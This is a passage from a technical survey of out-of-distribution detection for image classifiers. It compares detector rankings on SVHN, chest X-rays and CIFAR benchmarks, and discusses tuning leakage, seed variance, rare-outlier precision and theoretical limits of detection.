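*Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a ranking of detectors can change outside the usual benchmarks. It compares several detectors first on the SVHN test and then on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

They set up two tasks. In the first, a classifier learns to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the foreign images show fractures. In the second, it learns to tell lung opacity from fluid around the lung, and the foreign images show fractures or pneumonia. All the X-rays come from one collection, so the foreign ones differ mainly in the disease, much as in Ahmed and Courville's test with held-out CIFAR-10 classes. These are the AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

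| Detector | SVHN | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| ODIN | 96.4% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.0% | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| MSP | 93.9% | 67.8% | 45.8% |

Mahalanobis distance ranked first on SVHN but ranks last on the first X-ray task. On the second task, it comes well behind ODIN in second place, and its score is barely better than guessing. A hospital that used the SVHN test to choose a detector would therefore have chosen the wrong one for both tasks. The deep ensemble and MSP score below 50% on the second task, which means they tend to rate the foreign X-rays as more familiar than the ones they were trained to recognise.

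Berger and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the size of the layer in which they measured the distance, which had about 41,000 activations in the CIFAR-10 network and 401,000 in the X-ray network. But when they shrank the layer, the AUROC fell slightly. They then plotted the activations in two dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters, with the house numbers apart from them, while the two X-ray classes overlapped with each other and with the fractures. This overlap is a plausible cause, because fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class makes little sense when the classes are not separate, but a two-dimensional plot of so many activations can mislead.

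ODIN's advantage came from the step that nudges the pixels. That step alone scored 84.1% and 86.5%, while temperature scaling alone scored 67.8% and 44.4%, close to MSP. With two classes, temperature scaling should score close to MSP because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing both logits by the same number cannot change which image has the larger gap.

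The X-ray and CIFAR-10 tests differ in more than their images. The X-ray classifiers have two classes instead of ten, use a different network design, and are less accurate, at 89% and 76% against 95% on CIFAR-10. Less accurate classifiers tend to be worse at detecting unfamiliar images, which would explain a general fall in scores, but not why Mahalanobis distance lost 40 points on the first task when ODIN lost 12. ODIN's good result also doesn't make it a safe choice everywhere. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark it scores 82.9% and 88.0%, below MSP on both groups.

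### What pre-training changed

By 2021, researchers had recognised that detection methods did worse on "near" images, which resemble the training data, than on "far" ones, which don't. Fort and colleagues noted that, with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, several methods scored close to 99% at flagging SVHN's house numbers, but the best published score for flagging CIFAR-10 images was about 85%.

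A Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, first learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a very large labelled collection, and then trained on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis distance in its final features raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images to 96%. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one, Mahalanobis distance reached 98.5% and MSP 97.8%. A ResNet pre-trained on the same large collection scored lower, with 95.5% for Mahalanobis distance and 85.9% for MSP, so pre-training alone does not explain the Transformer's results.

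Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves. They looked at random images from both datasets, picked out those that belonged to CIFAR-10's ten classes, and achieved an AUROC of about 96%. They present this as a rough estimate, not as the best that people can do. The result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the images, which are tiny and often show closely related things.

These scores mean something different from those of a network that has seen only CIFAR-10. The network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has thousands of classes and probably covers most of what CIFAR-100 depicts. It has therefore probably seen many foxes and tulips already, and they count as unfamiliar only because they are not CIFAR-10 classes. That is the relevant definition for many applications, but high scores do not show that the network would also flag something absent from its pre-training.

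An experiment with CLIP in the same paper shows how easy the SVHN test can be for such a model. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so it can compare an image with any phrase. Using only the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.9%. Fort and colleagues then added the word "number" as a label for images from outside CIFAR-10, and the AUROC rose to 99.95%. When they instead added the names of all the CIFAR-100 classes to help detect CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose from 89.2% to only 94.7%. The scores with added labels are not fair measures of detection, because they rely on knowing in advance what the outside images contain. But they show that one word describes SVHN well enough for CLIP to detect it almost perfectly, while CIFAR-100 remains harder to detect even with a hundred class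 names.

### Results from 2026

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses CLIP without naming the foreign classes. It compares each image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of "negative" words from a dictionary database, chosen because they match the familiar images poorly. For CIFAR-10, the list has 70,000 entries. An image looks familiar if the class names account for most of its total similarity to the names and negative words. During testing, when the detector is confident that an image is foreign, it converts the image into an artificial phrase and adds that to the negative list.

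The error rates below follow Liang and colleagues' version of FPR95, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Foreign images | AUROC | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| SVHN | 99.97% | 0.06% |
| Textures | 99.57% | 0.41% |
| TinyImageNet | 98.45% | 10.60% |
| Places365 | 97.61% | 9.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.81% | 37.26% |

At that threshold, the detector would let through about 16 of SVHN's 26,032 test digits and more than 3,700 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, with the same familiar data in both cases. This leaves almost no room for improvement on SVHN but a great deal on CIFAR-100. The near and far groups also overlap in difficulty, since Places365 counts as far but has a lower AUROC than TinyImageNet, which counts as near.

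The detector learns during the test, which may inflate its SVHN score. Every unfamiliar image in that test is a digit, so the detector sees many similar examples, and each confident detection makes the next one easier. In real use, unfamiliar images are likely to be more varied and much rarer. Xu and colleagues varied the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar images in an ImageNet test and found that their detector stayed ahead of its closest rival, but that experiment did not cover CIFAR-10.

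The average scores have improved mainly on the far group. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this detector scores 99.3% on the far group, against 96.0% for outlier exposure on a small ResNet, but the two are almost level on the near group, at 95.1% and 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier at far-OOD detection but showed no clear advantage at near-OOD detection. With the full ImageNet as the familiar data, Xu and colleagues get 96.7% on the far group and 82.2% on the near group.

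The transformer that Fort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 98.5% on the same pair five years earlier, so 91.8% is not the limit on CIFAR-100. CLIP gets no such training here, only a handful of images from each familiar class, so its boundaries for "cat" or "truck" depend mostly on the words. The comparison suggests that training on the familiar classes helps a lot with near-OOD detection, while detecting house numbers hardly requires it.

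Methods that use only a CIFAR-10 network have improved more evenly. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds an ensemble of 50 networks from a single trained one. For each member, the method randomly changes the weights of one layer, then adjusts the next layer so that the network behaves as before on 1,024 training images. The members agree on images like those but can disagree on others. The method scores each image by the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities.

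On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark, this method scores 91.6% on the near group and 95.1% on the far group, slightly better than the 91.1% and 94.6% of an ordinary deep ensemble of five networks. Building the extra members takes under two minutes, while training the original network takes more than two hours. Quint chose the settings without using any foreign images, so they were not tuned to the test images.

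The ranking changes once more on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Quint's method beats Mahalanobis distance by 3.6 points on the near group and 1.8 on the far group. On ImageNet, with a pre-trained transformer, Mahalanobis distance is better by 2.3 and 4.7 points. According to Quint, this is because Mahalanobis distance separates foreign images best along feature directions where familiar images hardly vary, while the ensemble members respond mostly along directions where familiar images vary a lot. The whole ensemble can therefore miss an image that is unusual only along the low-variance directions.

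### How much a far-OOD score does predict

Zhang and colleagues plotted each method's near-OOD score on ImageNet against its far-OOD score and found the two roughly proportional, so a change that improves one is likely to improve the other. Near-OOD scores rise more slowly, and they suggest this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

Their CIFAR-10 results suggest the same. Ranking the 20 post-hoc detectors by near-OOD score gives almost the same order as ranking them by far-OOD score, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean identical orders). Much of that agreement comes from detectors that do badly on both groups. GradNorm, which computes its score from gradients, gets 54.9% on the near group and 57.6% on the far group, so either result alone is enough to reject it. Among the ten detectors with the best near-OOD scores, the correlation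 is 0.70. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, it is 0.64 for all 20.

A poor far-OOD score is therefore a good reason to drop a detector, at least for the kind of images in these benchmarks, but a high score is a weaker reason to choose one detector over another that also scores well. These correlations also use averages over several datasets, and scores on a single dataset such as SVHN are likely to predict less well.

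SVHN can hardly rank detectors that score at the very top of the scale. The half-point differences on SVHN between the three detectors that Yoon and colleagues tested did not predict how far apart they would be on recoloured digits.

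## How far can a reported score be trusted?

A detector's SVHN score can be too high because researchers tuned the detector on SVHN images, or because one training run happened to go well. Even a fair and repeatable score comes from a test in which most images are out-of-distribution, and few real systems will face such a mixture.

### Settings chosen with the test's own foreign images

Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and step size using 1,000 images set aside from each foreign dataset. They tried 210 combinations (10 temperatures and 21 step sizes) and kept the one that accepted the fewest of those images while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. They then scored the detector on the rest of the dataset. Lee and colleagues also used their 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN to fit the layer weights, so their detector learned from labelled examples which layers best separate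 the two datasets.

Both papers tuned the detector on different images from the ones used for scoring, but took both sets from the same source. Tuning therefore gave the detector information about the foreign data that it would not have in use. The best step size for one CIFAR-10 network was 0 for cropped LSUN scenes, 0.0006 for shrunken LSUN scenes and 0.0011 for shrunken TinyImageNet pictures. The published ODIN results therefore describe several slightly different detectors, each tuned for its own test, while a detector in use needs one setting for all inputs.

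Liang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They tuned on one out-of-distribution dataset, tested on others, and concluded that the choice of tuning dataset "appears to be unimportant". On another network, ODIN accepted 7.5% of shrunken TinyImageNet images as in-distribution with six of the seven tuning sets, and 14.9% with the seventh, cropped LSUN. This is decent evidence for the datasets they tried, which did not include SVHN.

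The choice of tuning images can matter a great deal on SVHN. When Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on altered CIFAR-10 images instead of foreign ones, it lost about 21 points on SVHN, but only 1.6 on TinyImageNet and 0.8 on LSUN with the same network. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of SVHN images it flagged fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN's share fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, which is below the 20.3% flagged by MSP, a method with no settings to tune.

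*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) reports the same problem more generally. When ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector are tuned on one foreign dataset and tested on all the others, the average AUROC of each varies widely with the tuning dataset.

Using separate validation data, as OpenOOD does, removes most of this advantage. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows a similar rule and notes that some earlier studies tuned directly on test samples. But researchers still have to choose the validation images. Random noise and adversarial examples are common substitutes, and they have their own settings, such as perturbation strength. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) finds no earlier formal treatment of tuning a detector without any foreign images.

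### A detector that trained on 5,000 house numbers

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) continues the practice more openly. It splits SVHN's 26,032 test images into 5,000 for calibration and 21,032 for evaluation. For each image, the detector computes a Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the class probabilities. A small network then combines these into one score. It learns to output 0.05 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.95 for out-of-distribution ones, half of which are from SVHN and half random noise.

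Ray describes the house numbers as optional, but the final version of the detector uses them, and the reported AUROC of 93.7% on SVHN comes from that version. The best rival in the comparison scored 87.8% without using any. Ray argues that the 93.7% reflects "genuine generalisation" because the detector never saw the 21,032 evaluation images. That rules out memorisation of individual pictures, but the result can't show how the detector would handle house numbers if it had never seen any, which is what the SVHN test is supposed to measure.

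The 5,000 images may not have helped much, though. Ray also trained a version of the detector with noise as the only foreign data. Its AUROC on SVHN was 92.2%, against 91.6% for the matching version with house numbers. The paper's text describes a drop to 89.1%, but the results table lists that figure under CIFAR-100. These are single runs, and the SVHN score has a standard deviation of 1.3 points across five runs, so a 0.6-point difference is too small to show that either version is better. Perhaps the small network can't learn anything specific to digits from only three numbers per image. Both versions include an extra training loss that the final one drops, so there is no noise-only version of the final detector to compare.

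A difference in classification accuracy probably matters more. Ray's network classifies 93.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.1% for the ordinary network behind the rival post-hoc detectors. Ray's 94.8% average over three foreign datasets also includes a perfect score on random noise of the kind the detector was trained on. The cleanest comparison is on a subset of CIFAR-100, where Ray's detector scores 90.8% and a deep ensemble, whose networks are more accurate than Ray's, scores 87.8%.

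### Training on SVHN as the outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues took the practice to its limit and used SVHN as the only source of outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They tried outlier exposure, and also a network with an eleventh output that learns only to tell CIFAR-10 images from the outliers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. These are the AUROCs:

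| Foreign images | No outliers (MSP) | Outlier exposure, SVHN | Eleventh output, SVHN | Eleventh output, Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Smooth noise | 78.3% | 91.2% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 79.4% | 83.6% | 65.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8% | 88.3% | 55.2% | 94.8% |
| OpenImages (photographs) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 48.6% | 91.4% |
| Uniform noise | 87.7% | 91.3% | 38.6% | 99.9% |
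| LSUN (scenes) | 91.6% | 91.7% | 37.3% | 99.6% |

When SVHN supplies the training outliers, the eleventh output detects house numbers perfectly, but it is close to guessing on ordinary photographs and worse than guessing on scenes. It also detects smooth noise almost perfectly, which suggests that it learned to flag smooth images. Outlier exposure is more consistent, probably because its score still depends on how confidently the classifier predicts a class. But its AUROC on CIFAR-100 and OpenImages barely differs from that of a classifier trained without outliers.

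The perfect score is unremarkable, because a network with labelled examples of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is solving an ordinary two-class problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that its ideal output is again q, the probability that the image is familiar:

q(x) = a · p_ID(x) / [a · p_ID(x) + (1 − a) · p_OOD(x)]

Here a is the share of familiar images, and p_ID and p_OOD are the densities of the familiar images and the outliers. If the foreign images in the test come from the same source as the outliers, no score can do better than this one.

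For any other foreign image, q can be badly misleading because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities. A photograph of a face might be extremely improbable both as a CIFAR-10 image and as a house number. If it is 1,000 times more probable as a CIFAR-10 image, then with a = 0.5 the network should give it q = 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%, and classify it as familiar.

### The same detector, trained again

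Published AUROCs for the same method can differ by more than 30 percentage points. For Mahalanobis distance in the final features, Lee and colleagues report 93.9% on the SVHN test, Tajwar and colleagues report 95.1%, and Ray reports 60.7%. The three used different networks, and Ray's was the least accurate, but a reader who had seen only one of these papers could not tell how unusual its figure was.

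Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, changed one detail of the experiment at a time. In one test they trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, varying only the random seed, which determines, for example, the starting weights. They computed seven OOD scores on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Two of the scores use the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of training data around an image with the density around its neighbours.

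| Score | Mean AUROC | Gap between best and worst run | Range of ranks among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 3.3 points | 1st to 3rd |
| Maximum logit | 84.4% | 4.8 points | 1st to 5th |
| Energy | 84.3% | 4.8 points | 2nd to 6th |
| LOF, ordinary distance | 83.0% | 27.8 points | 1st to 4th |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.3% | 23.0 points | 4th to 7th |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 76.8% | 50.0 points | 1st to 7th |
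| LOF, cosine distance | 70.8% | 22.4 points | 6th to 7th |

The nearest-neighbour score was the best of the seven scores in one run and the worst in another. Its AUROC differed by 50 points between its best and worst runs, and since AUROC cannot exceed 100%, the worst run was no better than guessing. Classification accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across the ten runs, so the classifier's ordinary results would not have revealed this variation.

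The choice of code matters too. Szyc and colleagues trained three public versions of ResNet, all with about 93% or 94% accuracy. Their AUROCs on SVHN, using the maximum logit, were 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%. The versions differ in size and design as well as in code, but readers could not tell which one was used if a paper's only description of the model was "ResNet". Within a single training run, the SVHN scores also rose and fell from one pass over the data to the next, long after accuracy had levelled off.

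When Szyc and colleagues drew 10,000 house numbers at random from about 72,000, and did this a hundred times, no score moved by more than a point. The experiment therefore has enough test images. A confidence interval computed from the images alone would be narrow, but it would leave out the main source of error, which is the network.

They attribute the instability to the features. A network is trained to put the boundaries between classes in the right places, and many arrangements of features allow that. The Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and LOF scores depend on the arrangement itself, which has to be estimated from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results, and it suggests that scores from a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, might be steadier. It fits their experiment with news articles less well, because across eight training runs of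 a language model, MSP varied by 35.7 points and Mahalanobis distance by only 8.3.

These gaps are larger than the improvements that papers often claim. Szyc and colleagues list the best and second-best detectors on eight groups of tests in an earlier version of OpenOOD, and the best leads by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Even MSP, the steadiest score in the table above, varied by 3.3 points. A comparison based on one network per method can easily put the wrong detector first.

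Still, a small lead can reflect a real difference even when scores vary widely between runs, because two post-hoc detectors can use the same trained network, which can raise or lower both scores together. With CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, energy beat the maximum logit in all ten of these runs, although each score varied by about 1.3 points and the average lead was 0.03, far too small to matter. The sensible way to compare two such detectors is to train several networks, score both detectors on each one, and report the differences.

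### Training digits or test digits

The mismatch between SVHN's official training set and its easier test set, described earlier, matters for some uses but not others. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the test set covers only part of the training set's range. They found that the mismatch barely affects digit classification, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long.

The mismatch in the standard SVHN test is harmless only if everyone uses the same set of digits, and not everyone does. Szyc and colleagues took the 72,000 digits in their resampling experiment from the training set, while Ray and many others use the test set, so the choice of set may explain part of the difference between their figures.

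Reversing the test causes a more serious problem, because SVHN then supplies the familiar images. The detector learns from one distribution and has to accept images from another, so rejecting a "familiar" digit might be a reasonable response to the difference. It is hard to predict whether this raises or lowers the score. Easier digits could make a classifier more confident and so improve MSP's results, but a detector that looks for unusual densities might flag them.

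The mismatch between SVHN's training and test sets does the most harm to generative models of SVHN, because they assign higher likelihoods to test digits than to training digits. Xiao and colleagues have published a remixed split that keeps both sets at their original sizes. On their measure of distance, the new training and test sets are as close as two random batches of training images. The new split is the better choice whenever SVHN is the in-distribution dataset, but its scores can't be compared with those from the original split.

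### What "unseen" means after training on the web

The SVHN house numbers are entirely new to a network that starts from random weights and trains only on CIFAR-10. Its training data included neither these images nor any other pictures of digits, and none of its classes is a digit. A model such as CLIP has almost certainly trained on pictures of street numbers, price tags and football shirts, and may have trained on some of the SVHN images. For such a model, the house numbers are clearly new only in the sense that the ten class names the researcher supplies do not include digits.

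A similar problem can arise without web data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes near-OOD tests that label one of the training classes as "OOD" after training. The detector's reference data then include the class it should flag, so the score may reflect this contamination rather than the detector's quality. Holding the class out before training avoids the mistake, but this would be hard to do for a model like CLIP, since it would mean removing every digit from its 400 million training pictures and training it again.

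For these models, as for the pre-trained Transformer, "unseen" therefore means only that the image belongs to none of the classes in the current task. A high SVHN score is very little evidence of how well a model would handle objects that did not exist when it was trained, or a rare disease that hardly appears on the web. A better test would use images that were made after the training data were collected and that show things with no close equivalent in those data.

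### When foreign images are rare

The test normally uses 26,032 SVHN images, which the detector should flag, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which it should not. If a detector flags 95% of the SVHN images and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it flags about 24,730 and 500 respectively, so 98% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose that only one input in 1,000 is foreign. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are foreign and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 familiar inputs, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are right, or 1.9%, even though the detector's rates of detection and false alarms have not changed.

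In general, if r is the share of foreign inputs, t the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of familiar inputs that it wrongly flags, then the precision, or share of flags that are right, is

precision = r · t / [r · t + (1 − r) · f]

For this detector:

| Share of inputs that are foreign | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 72% (the SVHN test) | 98.0% |
| 50% | 95.0% |
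| 10% | 67.9% |
| 1% | 16.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |

A detector with 1.9% precision can still be useful. Someone who checks the 5,090 flagged inputs will find 95 of the 100 foreign ones without looking at the other 94,910 inputs. That may work well for a hospital that has staff to review flagged scans, but very badly for a car that brakes at every flag.

Average precision and AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) depend on the proportion of foreign to familiar images in the test. On the SVHN test, Lee and colleagues report an AUPR for MSP of 94.0% when foreign images count as positive and 85.4% when familiar ones do. These two scores can't be compared directly, because a detector that guesses would get about 72% on the first and 28% on the second. The gap arises because the test has more house numbers than photographs. If only one input in 1,000 were foreign, guessing would get 0.1%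 with foreign images as positive.

The "detection error" that Liang and colleagues report also depends on the mixture, though less obviously. It is the share of all images that the detector misjudges when it accepts 95% of familiar images, assuming half of all images are foreign. On TinyImageNet patches, it was 19.9% for MSP and 4.7% for ODIN. With one foreign image in 1,000, the same detectors would have errors of 5.03% and 5.00%, because nearly all the mistakes would be false alarms, and the threshold fixes those at 5% of familiar images for both detectors. With this mixture, a detector that never flagged anything would have an error of 0.1%.

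AUROC does not depend on the share of familiar images in a test, because it compares images in pairs, one familiar and one unfamiliar. It is therefore a fair way to compare rankings across tests with different mixtures. This also follows from the formula for q, since changing the share of familiar images changes every value of q but not their order.

AUROC can't show whether a detector would be usable when foreign inputs are rare. The detector in the example could have an AUROC anywhere between 90.25% and 99.75%, depending on the rest of its curve. If one input in 1,000 is foreign, its precision at this threshold would be 1.9% whatever its AUROC. For half of its flags to be right while it still catches 95% of foreign images, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one familiar image in 1,000.

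The usual test is too small to measure a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 well. That rate is only ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the result would depend on the ten oddest photographs in the set, and chance alone would typically move the count by about three.

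## Can a classifier's score show that an image comes from another distribution?

Fair tuning and repeated training runs make an SVHN score more reliable, but they don't show what the score measures. A CIFAR-10 classifier learns to tell its ten classes apart, not what CIFAR-10 photographs have in common. Li and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuited to detecting images from another distribution, and that no change to the scoring formula will fix the problem.

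### Uncertain labels and unusual features

A score computed from the logits, such as MSP, measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is among its labels. This uncertainty can be high for an image from the training distribution that is hard to label, and an image from another distribution can get a wrong label with high confidence. A score computed from the features, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. An image from another distribution can still have features close to theirs if the classifier never needed to learn the properties that distinguish it.

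Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cars and trucks that receives a picture of a dog. A dog is easy to tell from either, but the network has learned only the features that separate cars from trucks. If the dog matches the trucks on those features, both kinds of score will be similar to a truck's.

A small network trained on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks was as confident about dogs as it was about trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of its test images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Cats were the only furry animals in the training data, so the network could classify anything furry as a cat without making a training error.

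### The same failures on ImageNet

Three classes are very few, so the results on ImageNet matter more. Many ImageNet pictures show things from several of its thousand classes, such as a keyboard next to a coffee mug. These pictures are familiar by any definition, but a classifier spreads its probability over several correct answers. When Li and colleagues used the logit-based scores to distinguish them from pictures of classes that ImageNet lacks, the AUROCs were only about 60%.

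Networks were also so confident about pictures of striped textures that the logit-based scores did little better than guessing at identifying them as foreign. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, a maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of foreign images on average.

For the feature-based scores, Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain about an image's origin. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and foreign images, which no real detector can do. Even with a very large transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100% on the images of missing classes. They call this error irreducible, meaning that no method based on those features could avoid it.

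That claim is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance both give curved boundaries, so a better method using the same features might make fewer errors. The result does show that the information is hard to extract, even with labelled examples of both groups.

Ordinary detectors scored well below the oracle. Li and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance without helping to separate the groups. They used the foreign images to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 directions, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset lowered the AUROC on others, and no one can tell from familiar images alone which directions will matter.

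*Decodable but Not Detectable* found a similar gap with scanned documents. Its four tests each held one type of document out of training. A classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and held-out documents separated them with AUROCs of 96% to 99%. A detector that used the same measurements, but was fitted only to familiar documents, reached 82% to 91%, so "not detectable" in the title is too strong for these four tests.

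### Three attempts at a repair

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign images, which ties its uncertainty more closely to an image's origin. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes, detection improved on most foreign datasets but not on handwritten digits. The training also lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on images of the ten known classes that looked different from the training images, such as blurred or noisy ones. This is a serious drawback for anyone who needs the classifier to work in bad weather or with a cheap camera, but it is not evidence that the resulting score fails to track origin.

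Another option is to add a class for images from other distributions. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The eleventh output trained on SVHN failed on photographs and scenes for much the same reason.

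A third approach measures the classifier's uncertainty about its own weights. Deep ensembles estimate this roughly by comparing several trained networks. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears with enough training data, even though images from other distributions can still appear. In a small experiment with three classes and a single trainable layer, more training data did make detection worse. But networks in a real ensemble also differ because they start from different random weights, and ensembles remain among the better detectors on CIFAR-10. The objection is sound for unlimited data, but the experiment is too small to show how much data it takes for the problem to matter.

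### Why density does not settle the question

A generative model learns about the images themselves, so its density p(x) might seem closer to the question of origin. The likelihood reversal on SVHN has already shown that low density can be a poor sign of foreignness. Li and colleagues argue that density is the wrong quantity even when the model is perfect. As the formula for q showed, the probability that an image is foreign rises with the ratio

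p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A model of the familiar images supplies only the bottom of this fraction.

They illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar and foreign numbers come from normal distributions with variance 1, with mean 0 for the familiar numbers and mean 2 for the foreign ones. The exact model of the familiar data has its peak at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same density. Flagging low density therefore flags many familiar numbers on the left, where foreign numbers almost never occur, and the AUROC is 85.5%. If the model's peak is moved far to the left, the model describes the familiar data very badly, but flagging low density now means flagging large numbers, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. No score can do better, because the logarithm of the ratio of foreign to familiar density is 2x − 2, which also ranks the numbers by size.

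If the foreign numbers had a mean of −2 instead, the badly placed model would score 7.9%. The right score depends on where the foreign data are, and we can't learn that from the familiar data.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 all have a density of 1. If someone records their squares instead, the density is 5 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 1, so a detector that flags low density starts to flag the larger numbers, although the data are the same. The ratio of two densities stays the same, because both change by the same factor at each point.

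Rarity can also be a misleading sign that an image comes from another distribution. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and breeds are equally common within each species, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the collection and each cat breed 5%. A model that learns these breed frequencies would rate any given dog as 100 times less probable than any given cat. Those probabilities describe the collection accurately, but they don't help detect that a horse comes from outside it.

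The same conflict appeared on real data. Li and colleagues described ImageNet features with one Gaussian cloud per class, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and then made the clouds' shape less and less accurate. At each step, the model fitted familiar images worse but detected images of missing classes better. The corrections described earlier, which subtract a compressor's figure or a second model's, can be seen as guesses about the top of the fraction, and how well they work depends on how good the guess is.

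### What "another distribution" means

The definition of OOD that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which treats an image and its correct label as a pair, has an exact form. Choose any share below 100%, say 99.9%. A second distribution is OOD if some region of pairs contains more than that share of its probability and none of the familiar distribution's. (The formal version requires the familiar share to be smaller than every positive number, which means zero.)

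The definition does not refer to a classifier, but it does include the label, which a detector is not given. New classes are always OOD under this definition, however closely their images resemble familiar ones, so a detector may be required to flag an image that does not contain enough information to identify it as OOD. For example, suppose that a pickup truck photographed from the front looks exactly like a big truck. "Pickup" is not a CIFAR-10 label, so the photograph paired with that label never occurs in CIFAR-10 and counts as OOD, but no detector could determine this from the photograph.

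Zhang and colleagues also state what a detector should minimise, which they call the open space risk:

risk = accepted share of OOD / (accepted share of OOD + accepted share of ID)

A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images and 5% of foreign ones has a risk of 5%. One that accepts only 1% of familiar images and no foreign ones is useless, yet its risk is zero. An evaluation also has to count how well the classifier performs its original task, and researchers more often use measures such as AUROC.

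### When detection is possible at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when familiar data alone are enough to learn a good detector. A learning method is given n labeled familiar examples and produces a rule that classifies familiar images and rejects foreign ones. By their strict definition, detection is learnable if the rule's average error approaches the best achievable error as n grows, at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

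If every combination is allowed, detection is not learnable with any useful set of rules. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from either source. Suppose that 20% of familiar images and 20% of foreign images fall in a shared region where nobody can tell them apart, and that a detector classifies all other images correctly. It must either accept or reject the shared images, so it makes errors either way.

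| Foreign share of all images | Error if it accepts the shared images | Error if it rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The better choice depends on how common foreign images are, and the training data contain no foreign images from which to estimate that. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition for learnability. For every foreign share α,

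lowest total error = (1 − α) · lowest error on ID + α · lowest error on OOD

The condition requires a single rule to do as well on both groups as two separate rules, each designed for one group. In the example, a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on foreign images, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 10% when the groups are equally large, so the condition fails.

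*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on the share of foreign images. The problem is therefore not limited to detectors with a fixed threshold.

Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions do not overlap. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, out-of-distribution data can lie in the gaps between the examples in any finite training set. Fang and colleagues prove that for fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Their result includes networks that use MSP, temperature scaling or energy as the score.

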